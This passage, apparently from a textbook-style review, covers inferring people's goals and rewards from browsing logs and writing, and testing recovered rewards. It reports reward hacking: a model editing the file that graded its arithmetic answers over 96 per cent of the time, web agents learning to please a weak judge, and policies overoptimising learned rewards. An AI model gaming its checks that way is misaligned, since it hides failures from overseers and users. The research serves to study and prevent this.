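The log also shows that the person stayed on kettle A's page for more than four minutes. They may have been interested, confused by the specifications, or away answering the door, and cleaning the data doesn't settle which. Chen and colleagues discarded video views longer than 879 seconds to remove accidental and idle playback. That is sensible on a platform of mostly short videos, but the same rule would delete the film about shipwrecks from the evening of hotels and harbours.

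Leaving a page is also ambiguous. The person who closed the tab may have learned the price they wanted, given up, or decided to buy kettle B from another shop. On a search engine, someone who reads the answer on the results page and leaves without clicking produces the same record as someone who found nothing.

Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, tried to recover these hidden states from 50,000 sessions of web searches, programming questions and film ratings. Language models labelled the sessions with six states, including finding what one needed, getting poor results and giving up. One model generated the labels, another generated objections to them, and a third step settled the disagreements. Three doctoral students separately labelled 500 sessions and agreed well, scoring 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The system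 matched their labels 92.4 per cent of the time, but the researchers had tuned it on those same sessions.

Agreement among onlookers is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody asked the searchers themselves. The web search log, from 2006, doesn't include the results pages, so neither the students nor the models could see whether an answer had been on the screen. Adding the labels also barely improved predictions of behaviour in that log. They helped more with film ratings, improving the prediction score by up to 6.6 per cent, but most of that gain remained when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

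Asking people directly helps, although the timing matters. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 182 conversations with AI chatbots straight away, and rated 71 of them again after a related event such as a booking confirmation. When people changed their trust rating, they mostly lowered it. Eight people are too few to say how common this is, but the result is reason to doubt that satisfaction at the end of a session measures whether the session served its purpose.

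A person's history can also help explain an ambiguous action. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who highlights a technical term and may want a definition, a comparison or the history of the idea. The system decides whether the present context is enough, and if not, it looks up how the same person's earlier actions were explained. This improved its accuracy in three settings. In the kettle example, a record of past evenings spent copying prices into a spreadsheet would be useful. However, IntPro chooses from a fixed list of intentions, so a history can't help it infer a goal that isn't on the list.

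The person in the kettle session was probably comparing kettles to buy one, though there is a substantial chance that they only wanted the prices. We don't know whether they found what they were looking for or whether they will return. Their reward function is even more uncertain. If they do want a kettle, the log still doesn't show how much extra they would pay for a quieter one, and someone may sort by price to skip the cheapest models rather than to find them.

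### How the site shapes the log

If the shop had sorted its results by price from the start, the person would have had no reason to do so, and the most informative event would be missing. With the original three goals, the remaining two events give buying a probability of 48 per cent, compared with 85 per cent when the sorting is included. The person and the goal are the same in both cases, but the page layout, like the links that opened in background tabs, affects what can be inferred from behaviour.

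The effect is harder to handle when a site changes in response to what it has inferred. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, propose doing this deliberately, with a method called the Interactive System Optimizer:

1. Collect logs and use IRL to infer how much reward users get from each state.
2. Compute how a user with those rewards would behave in the present system.
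3. Treat the system as the decision-maker, and find which state should follow each user action to give users the most inferred reward. Some limits remain, since a shop can't take payment before it has an address.
4. Let users adapt to the new system, collect new logs and repeat.

They tested it on simulated users. In the simpler of two tests, a system had 64 states. A quarter of them were worth 1 to the user and the rest were worth nothing. The table gives the average value of the system to users who behaved optimally. It also shows what the method achieved when it knew the true rewards.

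| Possible next states after each action | Original system | Rewards inferred from behaviour | True rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.86 | 4.08 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.04 | 4.21 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 4.21 |

Inferred rewards worked nearly as well as true ones in the more restricted systems, but captured only about a third of the available improvement when there were 32 possible next states. As the system adapted, the users' paths became more alike and most passed through the same states, so each round of logs contained less information about the other states. Successfully adapting a system to users' apparent preferences can therefore make their other preferences harder to infer.

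The method also assumes that all users want roughly the same thing, and that people who continue are getting something of value. Li and colleagues observe that people stop when they are either satisfied or frustrated. On a real site, someone clicking repeatedly through a confusing menu would count as satisfied. The simulated users had fixed rewards and never got lost like this, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with real clicks. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work applied IRL to interfaces to predict behaviour, such as where a half-finished pointer movement would end.

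Hu and colleagues point out that seeing tabs in named groups, even when helpful, may nudge people to browse in ways that fit the groups. If Ito labels a few tabs "Kettle Shopping" and the person then carries on shopping, the later clicks do not independently confirm that shopping was the goal.

### What studies of real users have measured

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use real logs. The ones described here test whether a model can describe a person's goal in words or predict what the person will do next. They do not fit reward functions.

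*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had an unusual advantage because the people in its data had said what they were doing. A phone manufacturer recorded 90 volunteers in March and April 2024 and asked them, whenever they switched apps, to describe briefly what they were using the app for. This produced 13,149 stated intentions, along with the corresponding taps and swipes. Language models generated another 59,362 intentions, which the researchers used only for training.

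After training on this data, the best models divided the stream of actions into the right segments every time. Two cues made this easier: a change of app marked the boundaries, and the descriptions of the actions named the app. Describing the intention was much harder, and the best model's descriptions scored 0.50 against what people had said, on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match. Yan and colleagues examined 100 correctly divided examples and found that most low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details. For example, a model might describe someone as ordering coffee when the person had wanted a latte without ice.

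Predicting the next intention was even harder. The best model chose the right category from about 120 options 54.2 per cent of the time. When an agent had to infer past intentions, predict the next one and carry it out, it succeeded in 22.7 per cent of cases. When it was given the true intention, it succeeded in 47.6 per cent, so wrong guesses about what people wanted accounted for a large part of the failures.

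These intentions are narrower than the goals of an evening's browsing. Yan and colleagues define an intention as something that maps directly onto a short series of actions, and the manufacturer rewrote people's answers as concise tasks. A goal like "seeing what's on" would not fit that format well.

Lu and colleagues tested how well models predict a shopper's next action, using 31,865 shopping sessions on Amazon. The best model working from instructions alone predicted 11.86 per cent of actions, and a small model trained on the logs predicted 17.26 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Exact prediction is also a severe test, because two people with the same goal would often fail to predict each other's actions. *Customer-R1* (2025), which uses a similar measure, counts a typed search as correct only if the model predicts the right box and the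 same text.

Predicting whether a session would end in a purchase should be easier. The trained model scored 33.86 per cent on F1, a measure that combines how many purchases a model finds with how often its purchase predictions are right. About 14 per cent of all sessions ended in a purchase. If the same was true of the test sessions, a program that always predicted a purchase would score about 24 per cent.

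Part of the trained model's success came from explanations that another language model invented for each click after the fact. Training on them raised the purchase score from 26.92 to 33.86 per cent. Lu and colleagues say the explanations were not meant to reproduce what shoppers thought. Plausible reasons can therefore improve predictions even if they aren't the shoppers' actual reasons. *OPeRA* (2025) collected explanations from shoppers themselves, which makes it better suited to studying goals. Only 6.4 per cent of the clicks in its data were purchases, while 20.8 per cent concerned reviews, so most of the evidence about what shoppers want comes from clicks that aren't purchases.

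Chen and colleagues tested newer models on three months of activity by 200 Kuaishou users. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, and most models had F1 scores below 40 per cent for actions such as liking and sharing. The models consistently overestimated how likely people were to act, and made different users look too much alike.

That bias matters if a language model supplies the probabilities used to score goals. Suppose the model underestimates how often shoppers put off a decision, and puts the chance that a buyer leaves the kettle shop without buying at 0.2 instead of 0.5. Among the four goals, the probability that the goal is to buy then falls from 60 to 37 per cent, and collecting prices becomes the most probable goal at 46 per cent.

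High accuracy wouldn't show that a model had learned what someone wants, either. Someone who opens the same news site every morning is easy to predict, whether they enjoy the news or dread it. Elsaghbini and colleagues predicted the next website correctly 80 per cent of the time from people's habits and the last ten sites they had visited, without inferring any goal. Adding a language model's summary of each user's interests improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. They did not compare their results with simply guessing that the person would stay on the same site, so it is unclear how much of the 80 per cent that guess would have achieved.

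### Giving an agent its goal in words

Developers who train web agents can state the goal instead of inferring it. In *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each task consists of a starting page and a written instruction. The agent browses real websites to complete the task. A judge model then uses the instruction, the agent's answer, recent screenshots and the record of its actions to label the run a success or a failure. The agent receives a positive reward if the judge labels the run a success and the agent kept to the required format.

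The agent attempts each task several times and learns from the differences between attempts. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the successful attempt gets a signal of about 1.7 while the others get about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, and the method discards the task for that round.

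A small model learned from 412 examples of successful browsing by a larger model and then practised on about 2,200 tasks. On a test of 300 tasks across 136 websites, practice raised its success rate from 47 to 67 per cent. On realistic shopping tasks, the rate rose from 48.7 to 64 per cent.

This approach needs no assumptions about how rational the person is, which options they noticed or what discount factor they use. It also avoids the problem of many rewards fitting the same clicks, because it infers nothing from them. The main concern becomes the quality of the judge. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker judge, the agent earned higher rewards in training but completed fewer tasks, because it had learned to satisfy the judge. A judge they trained for the purpose agreed with GPT-4.1, their original judge, on 89.8 per cent of 500 runs and worked about as well in training. That figure measures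 agreement between two models, so the person who wanted the task done might still disagree with both.

The judge can't supply a goal that the instruction leaves out. "Find the three cheapest kettles" could come from someone buying a kettle or someone writing a report. The same run would pass for both, though the buyer might then want help with paying and the report writer a spreadsheet. For the evening of browsing that ended in shipwrecks, no one could have written an instruction at eight o'clock. An instruction such as "show me something interesting" wouldn't solve this, because the judge would still have to decide what this person finds interesting.

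Such agents can still learn how to do things from human browsing. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) describes a system that turns recordings of people using websites into written skills, which cover when a procedure applies, its steps and how to tell that it has worked. Each recording comes with an instruction, and the system removes misclicks, idle waits and anything else that did not advance the task. This works when the task is known, but if the instruction for the evening had been to book a hotel, it would have removed the browsing about the harbour and the shipwrecks, along with nearly everything else the person chose to do.

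## Working through a case: creative writing

Suppose a poet writes an elegy that her brother will read aloud at a funeral. He stammers on hard consonants, so she avoids starting lines with them. One line in an early draft begins with "Cold", so she changes the word to "Still". Nothing in the printed poem shows that the line ever began with "Cold".

An observer of creative writing usually has only the finished text. A browsing log records what somebody did and in what order, but a printed poem doesn't show the deleted lines, the versions the writer nearly kept, or the order in which the writer composed it. If the observer treats each word as an action, taken in printed order, a poet who wrote the last line first will seem to have worked steadily towards it.

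Drafts would be valuable because each revision is a choice between two options that the writer certainly considered. In the example of the shopper and the peanuts, the observer had to guess what the shopper had noticed, but a writer who replaces one word with another must have noticed both.

The printed poem is also only one of many that the poet would have accepted. Suppose she liked four endings equally and used one of them. The reward function that best explains the printed poem ranks that ending as far above the other three as the method allows, even though she had no preference among them. Pooling many poems can correct this mistake, which rereading the one poem can't, but the reward function then describes what the poems have in common. It leaves out details particular to one poet, such as a brother who stammers.

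### Learning from published poems

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that uses only questions and expert answers to train a language model to reason before it answers. In the paper's poetry experiment, each question is a short prompt, such as a request for a free-verse poem about a child's memory of a father leaving, and the expert answer is a published poem.

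Ordinary fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the expert's answer. For a model that reasons before answering, that probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to the answer, and there are far too many to add up. RARO instead learns a reward $r(a,q)$ for giving answer $a$ to question $q$, and trains the model to maximise it.

To derive the learning rule, suppose the model's policy π maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

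$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a,q)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and α (which Cai and colleagues write as β) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles the entropy bonus in the causal entropy model, except that it pulls the policy towards the starting model instead of towards equal probabilities. The best policy is

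$$\pi_r(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\alpha}}{Z(q)}$$

where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula turns the objective into $\alpha \log Z(q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The divergence is zero only when π equals $\pi_r$, so no other policy does better.

The reward should make the expert answers as probable as possible under $\pi_r$. The log-probability of an expert answer is

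$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q) + \frac{r(a,q)}{\alpha} - \log Z(q)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the reward. The gradient of the second is $\nabla r(a,q)/\alpha$. Differentiating $\log Z(q)$ gives the same expression averaged over the policy's own answers, so the whole gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r(a,q)] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_r}[\nabla r(a',q)]\Big)$$

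Each step raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the model's answers. This is the maximum entropy gradient, which is observed feature counts minus expected ones, but with a neural network in place of the weighted features. In practice, the model being trained substitutes for $\pi_r$.

Suppose poems differ only in whether they end with a moral, experts end 30 per cent of their poems with one, and α is 1. The inferred reward for including a moral rather than leaving it out then depends on the starting model.

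| How often the starting model adds a moral | Inferred reward for a moral |
|---|---|
| 80% | −2.23 |
| 30% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.35 |

The poets are the same in all three rows. The reward describes how they differ from a particular language model, so comparing them with a different model can reverse the reward's sign.

### A critic that can call a tie

RARO's reward comes from a critic, a language model that also reasons before it decides. In the simplest version, the critic works like the discriminators described earlier. It labels each answer separately as the expert's or the model's, and the model earns a reward of 1 whenever the critic labels its answer as the expert's.

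Once the model gets good, a critic that sees one answer at a time has to guess whether the expert or the model wrote it, and its guesses add noise to the training. RARO therefore gives the critic the expert's answer and the model's answer together, unlabelled, and lets it pick one as the expert's or call a tie. The rewards for poetry were as follows.

| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Model earns |
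|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The model's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

A critic that can't tell two poems apart gets the same average reward for declaring a tie as for guessing, but a tie gives the model a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. For mathematics, Cai and colleagues set the critic's reward for a tie at 0.55, which makes a tie the better choice whenever the critic's confidence is below 55 per cent. After about 150 training steps on mathematics, roughly 70 per cent of the verdicts were ties. Removing the tie option lowered a small model's accuracy from 41.3 to 38.6 per cent.

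The same language model plays both roles, and half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of earlier answers. Without that store, the model learned to cycle through tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

For the poetry test, Cai and colleagues used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. The poets did not write to prompts. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each finished poem, based on its own reading of what the poem is about. GPT-5 also judged 256 generated poems against the originals on literary quality and on how well they followed the prompt. The table gives the results for models with 7 billion parameters, alongside those from a mathematics test with known answers.

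| Training | Mathematics: correct | Poetry: preferred to the expert's poem |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RARO, with the critic choosing among several attempts | 68.4% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 66.2% | not possible |

RARO's win rate of 25.0 per cent represents 64 wins in 256, compared with 15 wins for fine-tuning. That is a large gain for a small model trained without human ratings. But GPT-5 was the only judge, and it checked the poems against prompts it had written itself. This probably favours RARO's model, because it saw the prompt before writing and the poet did not.

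The fourth row is less encouraging. After training, Cai and colleagues had the model produce several answers and the critic pick a winner by knockout tournament. This helped a lot in mathematics. In poetry the win rate didn't change, although GPT-5's separate quality score rose slightly, from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. If the critic had learned what makes one poem better than another, its choices should have helped more.

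Training on poetry was also less stable. The rewards of the model and the critic oscillated, and Cai and colleagues report that the critic can prefer very different answers at different stages of training. They found it hard to extract a compact set of criteria from the critic's explanations. They leave open whether the oscillation is a fault in the training or reflects the many ways a poem can be good.

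### Combining resemblance with a success check

VARL, from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, is for tasks where a check exists but misses part of what people value. It multiplies the check by a discriminator's score:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(\phi(y), x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output. The function φ extracts the features that the discriminator receives, and $D$ is the estimated probability that those features came from a demonstration. An output that fails the check gets zero reward, whatever the value of $D$.

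If a set of features $z$ has probability $\rho(z)$ in the demonstrations and $\pi(z)$ in the model's outputs, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

In the story experiment, about 10 per cent of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of the stories from a model trained on the check alone. If tone were the only feature and the model's share were exactly half, an ominous story that passed the check would receive a reward of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other passing story would receive 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Training would therefore reduce the share of ominous stories until it reached 10 per cent, where both kinds would receive 0.5.

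The usual adversarial reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, would give the ominous story −1.61, which is worse than the zero a story gets for failing the check. Damani and colleagues chose the plain probability partly because it is never negative.

The stories come from a Reddit forum where people reply to writing prompts, with 25,000 prompts for training and 200 for testing. No program can check whether a story succeeds, so a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compares each generated story with a human reply to the same prompt. The generated story passes if Gemini picks it. Gemini also supplies the features, which are short notes on plot, characters, coherence, style and originality.

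A different judge, GPT-5.5, made the final comparison. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the check alone raised it slightly more, but produced stories that were much more alike. To measure this, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and averaged two measures across the features. The first, entropy, is higher when a model uses a wider range of styles. The second, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's proportions and the human ones. If tone is divided into ominous and other, and ominous stories make up 50 per cent of one set and 10 per cent of the other, the distance is 0.4.

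Training on the check alone produced the lowest entropy and the greatest distance from human stories. About 30 per cent of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to human ones. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the stories close to human ones but barely improved the win rate. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the win rate because the stories lost coherence and repeated themselves, as in one published sample where the hero's heart swells with joy three times.

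The choice of features strongly affects what the discriminator learns. When it received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung back and forth during training. Using summaries instead removed that shortcut, but the discriminator can then learn only what fits into a few sentences of notes. A summary of the elegy would mention its grief and plain language but almost certainly not its consonants.

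Programming offers a more reliable check, because tests can show whether a repaired program works. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 22,000 faulty programs with human repairs. VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50 to 65 per cent, while the model's changes stayed about as small as the programmers' own. A model trained on the tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs.

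Another experiment used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Models that were fine-tuned and then trained on this check cheated more than 96 per cent of the time. With VARL, the rate was 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Only a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating, so once the model began to cheat often, the discriminator could tell its answers from the demonstrations. A model writing stories can also cheat a judge model, but this result doesn't guarantee that VARL would prevent it as well, since a story that merely appeals to the judge model is harder to recognise than an edited file.

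### Judges that undervalue expert writing

A judge model's opinion of writing may be unreliable. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from well-written academic papers, had a language model write a replacement of similar length, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to compare it with the original. The judges preferred the model-written version 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged. When a language model first generated a rubric for the missing section and a judge scored both versions against it, the model-written version won every time.

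The generated rubrics were mostly lists of content to cover. They rewarded a section that summarised the whole paper and penalised an expert for leaving things out. This bias may be larger or smaller for fiction and poetry. In the RARO and VARL tests, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 usually chose the human versions, although the models they were compared with were small.

Li, Jin and colleagues repair the rubrics by assuming that expert writing ought to win:

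1. Collect passages by experts and a model's attempts at the same passages.
2. Have a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, so that the rubrics put the experts further ahead.
3. Train the writing model by reinforcement learning on the resulting rubrics.
4. Repeat until the revision can no longer find a gap between the experts and the model.

On papers that weren't used to revise the rubrics, the experts went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76. The new rubrics gave credit for selection and economy. The procedure resembles adversarial training, but its criteria are written in English, so a person can read them and object.

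For fiction, the model continued a story from the middle of a scene. The researchers used out-of-copyright books and developed the rubrics on work by authors with credentials such as a Pulitzer or Nobel prize. They discarded passages that a model could reproduce from memory. On a scale where the original author scores 10, one round of training raised a 27-billion-parameter model from 2.8 to 8.2. The best of the larger commercial models, which had not been trained on these rubrics, scored 6.8. In a small blind test, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's by 19 to 1. This is strong evidence that the model improved, but the test didn't compare its writing with the novelists'.

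There is some evidence that the rubrics measure quality. For academic papers, good human writing beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points, while poor human writing beat it by only 0.37. But training on the first set of paper rubrics raised the model's score on that set from 8.1 to 11.0, above the experts' 10, and lowered its score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0. It took another round of training to reverse that drop.

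The story rubrics also missed a change in sentence length that a reader could notice within a page. The novelists' sentences averaged 17 words, while the model's averaged 13 before training and 27 after. Adding a reward for matching the novelists on countable features, such as sentence length and punctuation, brought the model's average down to 20. Both trained versions scored 8.2 on the rubrics.

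### Rewards trained on preferences

Several teams have instead trained reward models on people's choices between two texts. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared, and added pairs on which several language models agreed. Their model writes an analysis of both stories before choosing one.

On 500 new pairs, the reward model agreed with the screenwriters 68.3 per cent of the time. A conventional reward model of the same size, which outputs only a score, managed 54.1 per cent, slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 60 and 62 per cent. Whether 68.3 per cent is good depends on how often two screenwriters agree with each other, and judges of creative writing often disagree. Human evaluators preferred stories from a model trained on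 this reward in 59.1 per cent of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and preferred Gemini's in 25.4 per cent, with the rest tied. The researchers acknowledge that the reward reflects the tastes of their particular annotators.

A reward for pleasing readers can conflict with what somebody asked for. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained a writing reward on 200,000 human comparisons. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this reward alone wrote better by their measures, but its accuracy on instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, fell from 83.4 to 80.4 per cent. In their example, an advertising slogan had to start with "X" and have no more than 15 words. A slogan that broke these rules scored 9.0, slightly higher than the 8.9 for one that followed them.

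Their remedy is to subtract a penalty δ from every text that breaks a rule, large enough to put it below the average of its group. For $n$ texts, of which $k$ break a rule,

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\, r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the rule-breaking texts and γ is the required distance below the average. Suppose three texts score 9, 8 and 2, the one with 8 breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2, or 4. The offending text drops to 4, the average drops to 5, and training makes texts like it less likely. With this change, the accuracy on instructions rose to 86.7 per cent.

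Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe another weakness of rewards that give each text a single score. Models trained on them often add a long explanation of how well the text meets the request, even when it doesn't. The paper's reward model instead compares two texts, using principles it generates for each comparison. During training, the second text is a random pick from the writing model's other attempts, so the method needs no expert text at that stage.

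A discriminator stops favouring any change once the model's poems are indistinguishable from the experts' poems, so it can't train the model to write better poems than theirs. A preference reward can lead the model to write something readers like better than the demonstrations, but it can also keep changing the model's writing long after its scores have stopped reflecting what readers like. Neither reward has access to the poet's reasons. For example, readers who don't know about the brother might well prefer the line that begins with "Cold".

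### Resembling an expert and sharing the expert's aim

The bug-fixing experiment is useful here because the programmers' main aim was clearly to make the programs work. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the discriminator alone, it learned to make small changes like a programmer's but did not repair more programs. The discriminator had learned to detect a reliable feature of human repairs rather than their purpose.

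RARO's results in mathematics suggest the opposite. Training against its critic raised accuracy from 44.2 to 57.5 per cent without a verifier. On a simpler arithmetic puzzle, a smaller model reached 54.4 per cent, close to the 57.7 per cent it reached with a verifier. The critic received only the question and the two answers, but it could work on the problem itself before deciding, and correctness was probably the clearest difference between the answers. A discriminator can therefore learn the purpose of a text when it can detect success and the model often fails. It is much less clear that a critic can do this for poems, because no calculation would settle which of two is better.

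Even a perfect discriminator detects only differences between the poets' writing and the model's. If both are grammatical, grammar earns no reward, even if the poets care about it a great deal. As the model improves, more of what the poets care about disappears from the reward, until nothing is left, as in the results-list example. Keeping an earlier discriminator wouldn't solve this, because it would reflect the faults of an earlier model.

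Pooling poems by many authors removes still more information about what each one wanted. Suppose two poets write equally admired elegies, one to comfort a family and the other to win a prize. A model trained on both could learn to write elegies like theirs. But if it offered each poet a more startling image for the last line, the poet competing for the prize might be delighted, while the one comforting a family might find it intrusive. A reward learned from the pooled poems gives no basis for treating them differently. More poems by other people wouldn't help, and more by the same poet would help only if she wanted the same thing each time.

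For many uses none of this matters. Someone who wants a readable story doesn't need a model that has inferred the objectives of the writers it learned from. A magazine that trained a model on its published stories to teach it the house style would want the output to resemble those stories. For such users, going from 15 wins to 64 against published poets, or from 2 to 22 per cent against human storytellers, is a real improvement. RARO's gain also came without a verifier or human ratings, though VARL's judge was given a short list of qualities to look for, such as coherence and tension.

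The difference matters when an assistant edits someone's own writing. A model trained to resemble published poets might strengthen the elegy by putting "Cold" back at the start of the line, even though the poet's drafts would show that she had already rejected the word. If she had removed hard consonants from several other lines, an assistant that saw the drafts could notice the pattern and ask her about it.

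## Testing a recovered objective before using it

An observer can test an inferred reward function in several ways before an assistant acts on it. The table lists these tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What passing shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict actions kept back from the fitting | The features and behavioural model can represent the behaviour | Which of the many rewards that fit is the person's |
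| Predict behaviour in a changed setting | The reward holds beyond the setting it came from | Settings that differ in other ways |
| Rank new outcomes as the person would | The reward agrees with the person about things they didn't do themselves | Outcomes that nobody has shown the person |
| Survive optimisation | A system trained on the reward does what the person wants | Longer training, or a more capable system |

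### Held-out actions and changed settings

The first test is to fit the reward to part of a log and use it to predict the rest. The two contradictory rewards for the two-page site, one making it unpleasant to open a page and the other making it enjoyable, do equally well because each click has the same probability under both. A table of how often the person chose each action does just as well, although it contains no reward. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, since a failure suggests that the features leave something out or the behavioural model is wrong.

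For the second test, the observer holds back all the data from one setting. A shop could fit a reward to what customers do on its phone site and then use it to predict what the same customers do on its laptop site.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a demanding version of this test in simulation. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in randomly generated tasks with 20 states. The researchers then tested each method in 1,000 settings with new transition probabilities and recorded how much reward it lost in the worst one. In one version, the ten training settings all differed to a similar degree, while in the other, some were near-duplicates and some were unusual.

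| Method | Loss, evenly different settings | Loss, unevenly different settings |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward from one setting | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copy the actions from one setting | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Infer a reward from all ten in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Infer a reward from the most informative settings | 0.029 | 0.126 |

A reward inferred from a single setting did worse than copying the demonstrator. Inferred rewards transferred better than a policy here only when the demonstrations came from several settings, although better transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward.

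A reward can also pass this test by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward that was learned in one small grid world and had clearly wrong values in a second. Agents trained on it still did almost as well in the second grid as agents trained on the true reward. In another grid that contained an object that destroys the goal, the same reward would have led the agent to that object.

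### Ranking answers with PARED

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested a reward that is simple enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer to a prompt by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both supplied by a language model, the proportions of five topics, and the answer's length. A logistic discriminator then estimates the probability $D$ that the answer is a demonstration, and the reward is the logarithm of $D$:

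$$D = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z + b)}}, \qquad r = \log D$$

The 44 terms in $z$ are the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair. The fitting finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Answers for adults and answers for children have separate weights.

The reward separated demonstrations from outputs well. On answers not used for fitting, its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random demonstration above a random output) was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

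The researchers then used the reward to choose between answers. A model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a judge model compared the one with the highest reward with another picked at random. In 800 comparisons, the highest-reward answer won 383, lost 275 and tied 142, so it won 58.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. For adults alone, the figure was 54.1 per cent, which could be due to chance.

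A difference in style could explain the gap between the two results. If GPT-5.1, which wrote the demonstrations, had one verbal habit that the other model lacked, a reward that detected only this habit would have an AUC of 1 but would rank the 16 answers at random. Wiliński and colleagues also found that the 16 answers were often very similar, so the choice among them often made little difference.

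One check tested how much of the separation came from which model wrote the answers. GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, and the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 when two different models wrote them. Some of that drop may reflect a smaller difference in quality, because GPT-5.1 probably writes fairly good answers without special instructions. But much of the original separation probably came from the difference between the models.

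The experiment provides limited evidence about people because a language model wrote the demonstrations. They reflect an instruction to write for an adult or a child rather than anyone's preferences, and GPT-5.1 probably follows one instruction more consistently than a group of human writers would. No child rated the answers written for children. The results are evidence that a small set of features can capture how one model's answers differ from another's, but the experiment did not test whether the same features would capture what a human writer was trying to do.

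Ranking attempts is sometimes the strongest test that researchers run on a recovered reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) evaluates its recovered rewards on maze and kitchen tasks by how well they support control, but on two higher-dimensional tasks it checks only whether the reward separates good attempts from poor ones.

### Training a system on the reward

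Optimisation is a harder test than ranking because training favours any output that earns a high reward, including outputs that are scored wrongly. Suppose a reward function scores 9,999 poems in every 10,000 correctly and gives the remaining one 1,000 points too many. Its average error on a random sample is only 0.1 points. A model trained to maximise this reward will learn to write only the overrated kind of poem, and the average error on its work will be 1,000 points.

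In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low test error in the learned reward function guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic distributions of test data for which the optimised policy can lose a great deal of true reward. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model.

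PARED's reward failed in this way when Wiliński and colleagues froze it and used it to train a small Qwen model that they had already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. During training, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, so the reward ranked the model's answers above the demonstrations more than 90 per cent of the time.

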